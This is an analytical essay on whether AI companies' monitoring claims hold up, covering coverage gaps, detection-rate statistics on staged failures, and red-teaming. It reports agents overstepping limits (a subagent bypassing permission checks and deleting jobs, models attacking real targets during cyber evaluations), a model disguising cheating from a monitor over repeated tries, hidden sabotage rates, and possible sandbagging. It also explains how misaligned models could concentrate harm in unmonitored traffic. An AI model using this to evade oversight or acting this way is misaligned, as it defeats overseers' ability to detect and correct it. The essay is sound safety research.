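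In the biology classifier case, Anthropic knew about the traffic but did not have the safeguard running on it. The traffic came from people hired through outside vendors to give feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, all of it ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, it amounted to about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so staff had no record of flags from this traffic to alert them.

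Anthropic went back through the transcripts it had kept, using one of its models as a classifier. Excluding deliberate red-teaming, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that getting meaningfully closer to a weapon would take sustained help over weeks rather than a few exchanges. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but the original assessment still doesn't hold. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low, and it has since revised that rating to low for the same period.

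This case concerns people misusing a model rather than an agent acting on its own, and the missing safeguard was a blocking classifier. The error would be just as easy to make with an offline monitor.

In the third case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that ran without the usual permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover them either. One subagent deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned about it from the missing jobs.

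Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Without a log, staff had no early warning and can't review what the agent wrote and did, so they can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate act. In the fourth cybersecurity incident, by contrast, staff found the problem late but could still review the model's output and actions. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the permission checks. But when it wrote the August report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

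Logging traffic without reading it is much better than not logging it, because the company can search the logs later, as Anthropic did in August. A single coverage percentage counts the traffic as unread in both cases.

### Does missing coverage act like a fixed cut in detection?

Anthropic argued in April that missing coverage resembles a fixed cut in the detection rate. If so, a company can treat a gap in coverage as if its monitor were somewhat worse. With 80% coverage, a monitor that flags 90% of the harmful acts it reads would count as one that flags 72% of all harmful acts.

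The argument holds if harmful acts fall on unread traffic by chance. To see what happens otherwise, let *c* be the traffic coverage, and suppose harmful acts are *k* times as common in unread traffic as in traffic the monitor reads. Then:

P(read | harmful) = c / (c + k(1 − c))

When *k* is 1, the share of harmful acts that the monitor reads equals *c*, as Anthropic's argument requires. If the monitor covers 80% of traffic, it reads only 44% of harmful acts at a *k* of 5 and 17% at a *k* of 20. In the second case, a 90% detection rate catches about 15% of all harmful acts. If all the harmful acts happen in the unread 20% of traffic, the monitor catches none, however good it is.

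A misaligned model could cause this concentration deliberately, but it would need to know or guess which activity the monitor reads and be able to do its harmful work elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in August that some of its gaps "could in principle be predicted by a sufficiently situationally aware AI", meaning one that understands its own circumstances well. Anthropic's evidence that current models don't know about these gaps is that Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name them when asked to guess the main weaknesses. This evidence has the same limits as it did in April.

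Harmful acts can also concentrate in unread traffic without any planning by the model. Companies often run risky work in unusual settings because of the same features that make it risky. In cybersecurity evaluations, for example, the task is to attack something, and the models run without the cyber safeguards that come with released versions. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations of this sort. The same outside partner built them, and in each incident the model had internet access by mistake.

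The two searches give a rough idea of how uneven the distribution was. The 141,000 transcripts in the first search make up about 0.03% of the 481 million in the second, yet they contained three of the four incidents. We can't calculate *k* from this, because Anthropic chose which transcripts to include and looked only for misuse of internet access. Even so, the incidents seem very unlikely to have been scattered across the company's traffic by chance. AISI's tests also suggest an uneven distribution. AISI ran one challenge 122 times, across several models, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately granted. In ten of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets, a far higher rate than anyone would expect in ordinary office use.

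Anthropic recognised a version of this danger in its April report. It wrote that some misaligned behaviour might appear mainly in contexts that also happen to offer good opportunities for impactful actions, and it expected such combinations to be "rare, but possible". The January incident had already happened by then, but the company did not discover it until August.

In Anthropic's defense, a company that skips traffic based on its judgment of risk may leave unread traffic that is safer than average. In that case, *k* is below 1 and the fixed cut is too pessimistic. Anthropic's sampling rates fit this pattern, since they are highest for common agent tools and potentially impactful actions. If the monitor read 50% of traffic and *k* were 0.1, it would read 91% of harmful acts.

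This depends on the company judging the risk correctly, and thezvi objects to one such judgement. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic leaves steps in which the agent makes no tool call out of monitoring, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. An agent could still use those steps to plan something or to persuade the user of something. thezvi would rather give every output some random chance of review, however harmless it seems, so that no activity is certain to go unread. That is a good way to discourage a model from hiding activity where it expects no review, but the sampling figures show that a very small random chance won't catch many rare acts.

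A larger random sample of normally unread traffic would also let a company test the fixed-cut argument. Staff could read, say, 5% of that traffic for a month and compare how often bad behaviour appears in it and in the traffic they always read. Serious sabotage would probably be too rare to compare, so they would have to count milder misbehaviour, such as agents working around restrictions. Milder misbehaviour is an imperfect substitute for sabotage, but counting it would be better than not measuring *k*.

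Anthropic's argument is sound for random gaps, such as those left by random sampling or by a fault that loses transcripts regardless of their content. It needs separate evidence for gaps tied to a particular tool, user or setting, and the incidents Anthropic has disclosed since April count against it for evaluations.

### What a traffic claim has to name

A company that wants to use traffic coverage in a safety case should be able to write a claim of roughly this form (the details are invented):

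> In June, agents in our two main coding tools took actions that could change shared systems, and our prompt-reading monitor read a random 25% of those actions. We logged evaluation traffic but did not read it. We have no logs of outside testers' use of the model.

The claim specifies a period, a monitor and the information available to it, a unit, a sampling rate, and the places it applies to. It also lists the places left out and which of those have logs. "We monitor 95% of agent activity" could also be true of the same system, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the missing 5% was a random sample of office work or every cybersecurity evaluation.

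The company should also explain how it knows that its list of places is complete. It shouldn't check the list only against the monitor's records, because a forgotten system won't appear there. The machines that run a model process every token, whichever tool or team the request came from, so a company could compare their token counts with those in its logs and its monitor. A large difference would show that something was missing, though not what or where. The comparison would probably have exposed the contractor traffic, given its volume, but it might not have revealed one employee's unlogged agent. If outside organisations run the model on their own machines, the company would need their figures too.

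Finally, to support the claim, the company needs a reason to think that harmful acts are no more common in the unread traffic than elsewhere. If it has no such reason for some part of its traffic, it should assume that the monitor would catch nothing there, and should rely on other safeguards instead.

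## What does a detection rate on staged failures show?

Companies measure detection rates mostly on staged failures, which are harmful cases that someone makes or chooses to test a monitor. A monitor can do well on a handful of these by luck, and staged cases may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Running more tests reduces the role of luck but doesn't make the cases more realistic.

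### How much a small test can support

Suppose a monitor flags *k* of *n* staged cases. The observed rate, *k*/*n*, is the best single guess at how often it flags cases of that kind. A safety case needs something more cautious, usually a 95% confidence bound, which is a limit computed by a method that gives a true limit in at least 95% of repetitions. For a detection rate, the standard choice is the exact binomial lower bound, the value of *p* that solves this equation:

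Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The left side is the chance that a monitor with detection rate *p* flags at least *k* of the *n* cases. If the monitor's true rate were below the solution, it would have had less than a 5% chance of flagging at least *k* cases.

When the monitor misses nothing, only the last term of the sum remains, so pⁿ = 0.05 and:

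lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For three cases, this gives 37%, because a monitor that catches 37% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37) of catching three in a row.

The table applies the bound to results Anthropic published in April 2026. The last row comes from 69 transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview achieved a harmful side objective on a Linux system.

| Test | Flagged or passed on | Observed rate | 95% lower bound |
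|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misaligned models | 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| Internal red-team transcripts | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
| Real transcripts with reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 | 71% | 34% |
| Red-team transcripts kept by the second-stage filter | 4 of 5 | 80% | 34% |
| Linux side objectives | 64 of 69 | 93% | 85% |

The perfect score on three models supports only a slightly stronger claim than five out of seven does. The monitor's detection rate is probably much higher than 37%, but this test alone can't rule out a rate that low. Anthropic's tables don't give the number of transcripts for several of the more impressive results, including the 96% and 97% on staged sabotage, so an outsider can't compute a bound for them.

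Larger tests give much tighter bounds. The company in the deletion example, whose monitor flagged 184 of 200 staged deletions, gets a lower bound of about 88%, which is enough to support its claim of 85%. But a company that wants to claim a very high detection rate needs many tests, and a single miss increases that number by more than half.

| Detection rate to support at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
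|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Each number in the middle column is roughly three divided by the miss rate the company wants to rule out, so ruling out a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

These numbers hold only if the testers fix the size of the test beforehand and don't adjust the monitor during testing. Suppose the monitor misses four of 299 cases, the team adjusts it until it catches those four, and it then passes the same 299 without a miss. The team can't claim a 99% detection rate, because it fitted the monitor to those cases, so it needs to test the adjusted monitor on 299 new ones.

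### Near-copies of one scenario

The binomial formula also treats every test as independent. If staff write 200 deletion transcripts from one template and change only the file names, the monitor will tend to flag or miss them together. The team would then learn little from the 200 tests about how well the monitor catches other deletions.

Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as pupils within schools, have a standard adjustment for this problem. If each scenario appears in *m* versions, and ρ is the correlation between results on versions of the same scenario, then:

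effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, versions of the same template count as separate tests, and when it is 1, the extra versions add no information. Suppose the 200 transcripts come from ten templates, with 20 versions of each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number of tests is then about 19. If the monitor flagged all 200 transcripts, the lower bound on its detection rate would be about 85%, compared with 98.5% for 200 separate tests.

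In one test from Anthropic's April results, the monitor flagged 87% of runs across 20 scenarios, each run three times. Counted as 60 separate tests, that supports a detection rate of at least 77%. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would effectively be only 20 tests, and the lower bound would be about 66%. The right bound is probably between the two. Repeated runs help to show how much the monitor's verdict varies on the same scenario, but they can't replace new scenarios.

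In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They computed their intervals by resampling, which accounts for several transcripts coming from the same task. A computer draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, then draws transcripts within each task and recalculates the miss rate. The spread of results over 2,000 rounds shows how much the miss rate depends on which tasks were in the test. In one set of 100 staged transcripts, the monitor missed 23%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%. Treating the transcripts as independent would have given an interval of roughly 15% to 32%, which is too narrow.

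### Planted faults in software

Suppose a company avoids all of these mistakes and its monitor flags 3,000 out of 3,000 well-varied staged cases. It can claim a detection rate of 99.9% for cases produced in that way. If real failures look different, another 30,000 cases of the same sort won't show how often the monitor catches them.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns about studies that recruit people with a disease separately from people without it. Such studies tend to pick patients with more clear-cut conditions than those seen in a clinic. A test that recognises advanced disease may do much worse on early disease. People who stage AI failures are also tempted to pick clear-cut cases, because they need cases that everyone agrees are harmful.

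Software engineers have worked on a closer parallel for decades. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed a method, now called fault seeding, for estimating how many faults remain in a program. An engineer plants some faults, and testers then look for faults of any kind. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults, the engineer infers that they also found about 80% of the real ones. If they found 40 real faults, the program probably started with 50 and still has ten.

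This calculation assumes that the planted faults are as easy to find as the real ones. If the testers find 80% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the 40 real faults they found leave another 40 in the program, four times the engineer's estimate of 10. A company makes the same assumption when it applies a detection rate from staged failures to real AI failures.

Mutation testing automates the planting of faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and engineers count how many of these "mutants" their tests catch. For example, a bank's program might allow a withdrawal when the balance is at least the amount requested. A mutant that requires the balance to be *more than* that amount goes wrong only when the two are equal, so only a test of that case exposes it.

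Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them. Engineers have to exclude these before calculating a detection rate. Staged AI failures need a similar check, since an agent told to do something harmful may not manage it. For their main miss rate, Griffin and colleagues count only transcripts in which the agent completed the harmful task.

Mutants are useful only if tests that catch them also tend to catch real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 357 real faults from five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. According to the abstract, there was a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, even after controlling for how much of the program's code each set of tests ran. This control matters because tests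 that run more code tend to catch more faults of every kind. The paper also reports inherent limitations in using mutants this way.

This correlation is good evidence for using mutants to compare two sets of tests, but weaker evidence for treating a mutant detection rate as the detection rate for real faults. The correlation would still be strong if tests that caught 90% of mutants caught only 60% of real faults, and tests that caught 70% of mutants caught only 40%.

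Andrews (2005) found that software faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults. If hand-written AI failures are also harder to detect than real ones, the detection rate on staged failures would understate how often the monitor catches real failures. Neither a company nor its critics should assume in advance that the staged rate is too low or too high.

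### Is there similar evidence for staged AI failures?

So far, nobody seems to have tested whether AI monitors that catch more staged failures also catch more real ones, as Just and colleagues did for software tests using mutants and real faults. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the question, mostly those on deception.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. Luikham collected two kinds of lies from one open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct: lies the prompt told it to tell, and lies it told without instruction when the scenario gave it a reason to deceive, which it sometimes did. Luikham then trained simple detectors, which read the model's internal activity rather than its text, on one kind of lie and tested them on the other.

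| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 100% |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 98% |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 93% |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 89% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly. A tester whose only examples of lying were instructed lies would have seen a perfect score and had no warning of the drop to 89%.

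The drop was far larger when the detectors also had to classify the type of lie. Detectors trained on instructed lies correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for detectors trained on spontaneous lies. The detectors trained on instructed lies still labelled nearly all the honest answers correctly, so a check for false alarms wouldn't have revealed the problem.

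Luikham studied only one model, and another model wrote the scenarios. The "spontaneous" lies came from situations designed to tempt the model, so they are only somewhat closer to real failures. We can't transfer the percentages to a monitor that reads an agent's transcripts. The study does show that a detector can look perfect on one kind of lie and do noticeably worse on another kind from the same model.

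Researchers sometimes try to approximate real failures by training a model to misbehave rather than telling it to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a team that was initially optimistic about this approach but lost confidence in it. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, but may not change what it believes or plans. A model trained to lie more often might learn something like a reflex, and a detector that recognises the reflex could still miss a planned lie. The paper does not rule out that fine-tuning could produce real strategic deception, but says that each case needs careful evidence.

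*Did you lie?* (2026) uses both methods, testing lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hide some behaviour. This is a sensible way to find out whether a detector's performance depends on how the lying came about. The paper acknowledges that the two methods omit some things that could matter, such as a wider range of motives. Its selection of models also shows how spectrum bias can get into a test. The researchers left out one trained model because it did not lie consistently enough to produce training data for the detectors. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a real misaligned model might well lie inconsistently.

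The best evidence for monitors that read an agent's transcripts comes from Griffin and colleagues. They kept the agent, the monitor and the tasks the same but varied how they produced the staged cases, and the measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%. A company that used only one method could honestly have reported almost any figure in that range.

A detection rate on staged failures is hard to interpret partly because staging leaves traces. Testers often give an agent a secret harmful instruction and remove it from the transcript before the monitor reads it. The agent may still mention its "side task", an odd phrase if it has only one task, and the monitor often quotes that phrase when explaining why it flagged the transcript. A real failure may not contain such a clue. Other traces make staged failures harder to flag, so shifting the detection rate in one direction can't correct for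 the effects of staging.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that a developer needs a "legitimacy argument", an explicit explanation of why results on staged cases are evidence about deployment. They regard making a convincing one as an open problem. Their own study is also limited as evidence about deployment, because its agent was less capable than its monitor, while agents at most AI companies are at least as capable as their monitors.

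There is also a little evidence from real failures. Anthropic re-ran part of its offline monitoring on three of its four cybersecurity incidents. The monitor would have flagged two and probably missed the third. Two out of three only supports a claim that the detection rate is at least about 14%, so the result rules out little. It also can't be fairly compared with the 97% on staged sabotage, because the monitor is mainly meant to catch sabotage and the models in these incidents were behaving recklessly.

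The incidents show that real failures can take forms the testers hadn't thought to stage. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such exercises, but expects that other gaps remain. It also says that building alignment evaluations that are representative of a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

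A study like Just's would need a few hundred real failures and several monitors, or several versions of one monitor, to test whether those that score better on staged cases also catch more of the real ones. Severe failures are too rare for this, so researchers would again have to use milder misbehaviour. Companies with millions of transcripts probably have enough examples already. A poor correlation on these milder cases would be a strong reason to distrust the staged tests, but a good one wouldn't prove that staged sabotage resembles real sabotage.

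### When people read only what the monitor flags

Those real failures are hard to collect. To measure a detection rate, a company has to know how many failures its monitor missed, but people who read only flagged transcripts never see the missed ones. The monitor caught every failure they know about, so its detection rate appears to be 100%.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test looked abnormal. Begg and Greenes published a way to correct for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an invented example with 500 patients.

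| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, 55 had the disease and the scan had detected 50 of them, an apparent detection rate of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The correction scales each group's biopsy results up to the whole group. The 50 cases found in the abnormal group become about 67, and the five found in the normal group become 50. The scan therefore detected 67 of about 117 cases, or 57%.

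The correction works only if doctors used the scan result alone to choose whom to biopsy. If they also picked patients who looked ill, the 40 biopsied patients do not represent the other 360. A company that checks a monitor against employees' reports of misbehaving agents has the same problem because, as GovAI points out, employees may catch only the obvious cases.

The corrected detection rate also becomes very unstable when the number of missed cases is small. In the same example, the rate is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cases, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. Cronin and Vickers argue that a sound method's result should not change so much because of one patient in 500. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that rate to 70%. This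 problem will affect good monitors more often, since they leave fewer missed cases to find.

Medical researchers often overlook the bias. One review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. AI companies have no obvious reason to do better, especially when they can count flags automatically but have to pay people to look for misses.

A company that reads only the flagged transcripts can still get a sound figure for the share of them that are harmful. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such predictive values remain unbiased as long as the test result alone decides which cases people check. The company can therefore truthfully report that one flag in 15 was a real problem, but it can't work out from this how many problems the monitor missed.

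### Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts

The remedy is for people to read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. Suppose a company has ten million unflagged transcripts, and staff read 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful. The formula for miss-free tests then gives an upper bound of 0.1%, at 95% confidence, on the share of unflagged transcripts that are harmful.

A rate of 0.1% across ten million unflagged transcripts would mean 10,000 missed failures. If the monitor flagged 50 harmful transcripts in the same period, the sample is consistent with 50 failures in total, all caught, and also with 10,050 failures, of which the monitor caught about 0.5%. The company has learned that harmful transcripts are rare, but it has learned almost nothing about its monitor's detection rate.

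To show that the monitor caught at least half of the failures, the company would have to rule out there being more than 50 harmful transcripts among the ten million. Staff would need to read nearly 600,000 transcripts without finding a harmful one. At five minutes each, that would take 25 people about a year, or 50,000 hours in total.

A company can use its readers' time better by dividing the transcripts by the monitor's suspicion score. If 100,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold, finding no failures in a random sample of 3,000 of them limits the missed failures in that group to about 100. This is a good way to check whether the threshold is too high. But the most worrying failures are those with very low suspicion scores, which are among the other 9.9 million transcripts that this sample doesn't cover.

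Human readers also miss harmful transcripts. If they recognise only half of those they read, the bound in the original example doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 transcripts. A person who spends five minutes on a transcript may be no better than the monitor at spotting subtle sabotage.

Anthropic reported in April that researchers had spent tens of hours on this kind of review, reading transcripts from settings such as training, where Claude models act as monitors or graders. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and did not find many important misses. This is useful evidence that the monitors don't overlook common problems. But Anthropic did not say how many transcripts the researchers picked at random, and tens of hours is only enough time to read a small sample. If they read 200 random transcripts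 and found no misses, up to 1.5% of the transcripts the monitor had passed could still contain one.

Random reading is therefore most useful for frequent, mild misbehaviour, where a few thousand transcripts will contain enough examples to estimate a detection rate. For rare and severe failures a company has to fall back on staged cases, and its claim should be about those cases. With invented details, a well-supported version would be:

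> In June, our production monitor flagged all 300 of the separately written deletion cases in our test set, so we are 95% confident that it flags at least 99% of cases written this way.

To claim that "our monitor catches at least 99% of unauthorised deletions by our agents", the company would need both the test result and evidence that its agents' real deletions are no harder to recognise than the ones its staff wrote.

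## How much red-teaming is enough to support a claim?

A monitor that flags all 300 deletions in a test set may still miss one that somebody designed to get past it. Red teams are people or models who try to find such cases before a misaligned agent does. No fixed number of hours of red-teaming is enough. The claim a company can make depends on how the team's skill, time and access compare with those of the adversary the company is worried about, and on whether the team would probably have found a weakness if there was one.

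### Searching and sampling

If staff draw 500 harmful transcripts at random and the monitor misses five, the miss rate is about 1%, and other staff repeating this would get a similar figure. If a red team instead makes 500 attempts to get something past the monitor and succeeds five times, the 1% means much less, because a more skilled team might have succeeded 50 times. The same team could also have raised its figure to about 50% by repeating one of its successful attempts another 500 times.

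Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial when each attempt is based on the results of the last. A second trial requires someone else to start over without the first expert's findings. A company therefore can't treat the attempts from one campaign as separate trials in the binomial formula it uses for staged tests.

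Red-team exercises vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, in which the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks and the participants from lay people to licensed professionals. It also tested how much the instructions matter by having one AI attacker make 22,500 attempts to get harmful output from five models. Attempts succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between. These patterns may not carry over to monitors, since the targets were language models, but a company should still publish a red team's instructions along with its results.

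Incentives may also make a red team search less hard than an attacker would. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners described red-teaming that came at the end of development, when any finding could force expensive rework. This timing often set unspoken limits on what the team could challenge.

### When the red team finds nothing

A red team may fail to get past a monitor because the monitor is good or because the red team is poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a company's security plans on this basis, arguing that red-teaming provides evidence but does not prove that a safeguard is sufficient, so the company should explain why it thinks the safeguard is sufficient.

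Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a system known to have the problem. For a monitor, staff could weaken several copies in known ways and see how often the team finds the weakness. Suppose it does so in 90% of the weakened copies, and also reports a serious weakness in 10% of monitors that are in fact good enough. If the team then finds nothing in the real monitor, the odds that this monitor is weak change by a factor of:

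P(nothing found | weak) / P(nothing found | good enough) = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A reviewer who began at even odds should now put the chance that the monitor is weak at 10%. If the team had found only 30% of the planted weaknesses, the reviewer should lower that estimate only to 44%. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their red-teaming succeeds on those models.

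Planted weaknesses, like planted software faults, may be easier to find than natural ones. But a red team that can't find the planted weaknesses has provided very little evidence about the natural ones.

### The average strategy and the best one

Suppose a red team tries ten strategies equally often. The monitor flags 99% of the attempts that use nine of them, and none that use the tenth. Its average detection rate is 89%, and its rate against the best strategy is zero. The rate in real use depends on *w*, the chance that a misbehaving agent uses the strategy that works:

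detection rate = 0.99 × (1 − w)

An agent that picks at random among the ten strategies has a *w* of 0.1, which gives the 89% average. If *w* is 0.5, the detection rate falls to about 50%, and an agent that knows which strategy works will always escape. The red team can measure how often the monitor catches each strategy, but *w* depends on what the agent knows and how it chooses. A company that quotes the average is assuming that its agents would choose each strategy about as often as the red team did.

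The 2026 exercise at Anthropic showed this pattern, with high detection for most strategies and almost none for the best one. A claim of a high detection rate in real use therefore needs evidence that *w* is small.

Results also depend on how many tries count as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers compare success rates calculated in different ways, some from a single try and others from the best of many. If a strategy gets past a monitor 5% of the time, a team that tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Neither figure alone describes the danger from a real agent, which needs only one success. The monitor would flag about 47 of the agent's 50 tries, and somebody would probably notice.

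### Effort and new findings

A red team can usefully measure how much effort it takes to get the first harmful case past the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute has done something similar for safeguards against misuse. Computer Weekly reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement.

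In 2025, UK AISI described how a developer could use such measurements in a safety case. Red teams estimate how much extra effort each part of the safeguards requires of an attacker. The developer combines these estimates and uses them in a model of how much the extra effort would deter real misuse. UK AISI's guidance also includes *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, and a template of questions for developers to answer.

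Red-teaming effort can be measured in tries as well as hours. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to disguise examples of cheating on training tasks from the monitor that reads training data. When Mythos Preview had one try per example, the monitor still flagged every example often enough for staff to treat it as severe. When it had up to 50 tries with feedback, about 40% of the examples fell below that level. Anthropic concluded that the monitor withstands a single try but not repeated attempts to beat it. Anthropic considers the 50-try test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Reporting the number of tries is useful because readers can see how much effort the claim covers and judge for themselves whether that is enough.

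The rate of new findings helps a company decide when to stop red-teaming. If a team finds 12 weaknesses in its first week, five in its second and one in its third, a fourth week will probably add little. The company should set the stopping rule beforehand, for example 15 working days without a new severe weakness. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop when findings pause by chance. Publishing the date of each finding from the exercises that METR staff carried out at Anthropic and OpenAI would let outsiders see whether discoveries had slowed by the end.

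If a red team starts finding new weaknesses more slowly, it may only have run out of ideas. A new team with a different background might find nine more weaknesses in its first week, so the company should bring in such a team before concluding that few remain.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A company can use two red teams to estimate how many weaknesses neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

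Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses and team B, working separately, finds 15. Six are on both lists. Team B therefore found six of team A's 20, or 30%. If B found 30% of all the weaknesses there are, its 15 findings imply a total of 50:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different weaknesses, which leaves an estimated 21 that nobody has found.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the teams had found five weaknesses in common, the estimate would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43. A standard correction for small numbers gives 47, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 80. The teams also have to decide when two findings are the same weakness, and merging or splitting a few findings can change the estimate just as much.

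A bigger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Red-teamers read the same papers, use the same tools and often work from the same instructions. Suppose the monitor has 200 weaknesses, of which 50 are of a familiar kind and 150 are of a kind that neither team thinks to look for. Team A finds 40% of the familiar ones (20), team B finds 30% (15), and by chance six are found by both. The estimate is again 50, because the method counts only weaknesses that teams like these could find, and 171 of the 200 remain unfound.

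The estimate can be too low even if the teams have nothing in common, because some weaknesses are easier for everyone to find. If each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 easy weaknesses and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones, each team finds about 18, and about ten of those are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 32, when the true number is 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company tells one team to attack the monitor's prompts and the other to look for unmonitored systems, the teams will find few of the same weaknesses, which inflates the estimate. But when two similar teams search the same system, a company should treat the result as a minimum. A small estimate is only weak evidence that no work remains, though a large one is good evidence that it does. The estimate also doesn't account for severity, even though one severe weakness can matter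 more than 20 minor ones.

### The argument from limited capability

A company that knows its monitor has weaknesses can still argue that its models wouldn't exploit them. If skilled people with inside access needed weeks to find a way past the monitor, a less capable model with less access is unlikely to find one.

At its best, this is a strong argument. A red-teamer can study the monitor's settings, take private notes, try an attack, see the result and try again. An agent at work usually can't see whether the monitor flagged it, and a failed attempt may get it shut down. It may also have to plan in text that the monitor reads. METR found early in 2026 that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks and were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering. At Anthropic, the monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks devised by models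 that were given varying amounts of detail about the best human strategy.

The claim about needing weeks is weaker. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic but got past existing monitors with "modest effort". METR still concluded that this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The argument therefore depends on a model having to plan where the monitor can see it, and the length of the exercise adds little support.

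Even this better version has several defeaters, one of which is that models keep improving. On SHADE-Arena's hidden-sabotage tasks, earlier Claude models using long written reasoning succeeded unnoticed in about 0% of attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in about 3.8%. That rate is still low, but a company can no longer treat it as zero. METR also found that agents can complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, if progress is easy to check. In its assessment of February and March 2026, METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to shut down.

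Descriptions of known weaknesses can also leak to a model through its training data, its prompt or the company's own files. The model may then need very little skill to exploit a weakness that may have taken great skill to find. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses competently, but this judgement applied only if the prompt didn't contain details of them. The company can answer this defeater by fixing the weaknesses and keeping red-team reports where agents can't read them.

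A red team makes hundreds or thousands of attempts, while a company's agents may run millions of sessions, so a strategy that rarely appears in any one session may still turn up somewhere. If an agent stumbled on a working strategy in one session in 100,000, ten million sessions would contain about 100 such cases, although failed attempts would also raise flags, which helps the company.

Finally, a model might deliberately underperform when the company tests its capabilities. Anthropic tried to raise Mythos Preview's score on SHADE-Arena with improved prompts and with a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither raised it significantly, so ordinary refusals probably weren't holding the score down. But Anthropic could not rule out underperformance for other reasons, because Mythos Preview can probably recognise these tasks as tests.

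Another weakness of the comparison with people is that AI systems may notice threats that humans don't, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out. A model can be worse than a red-teamer at most things and still find an attack route the red-teamer didn't consider.

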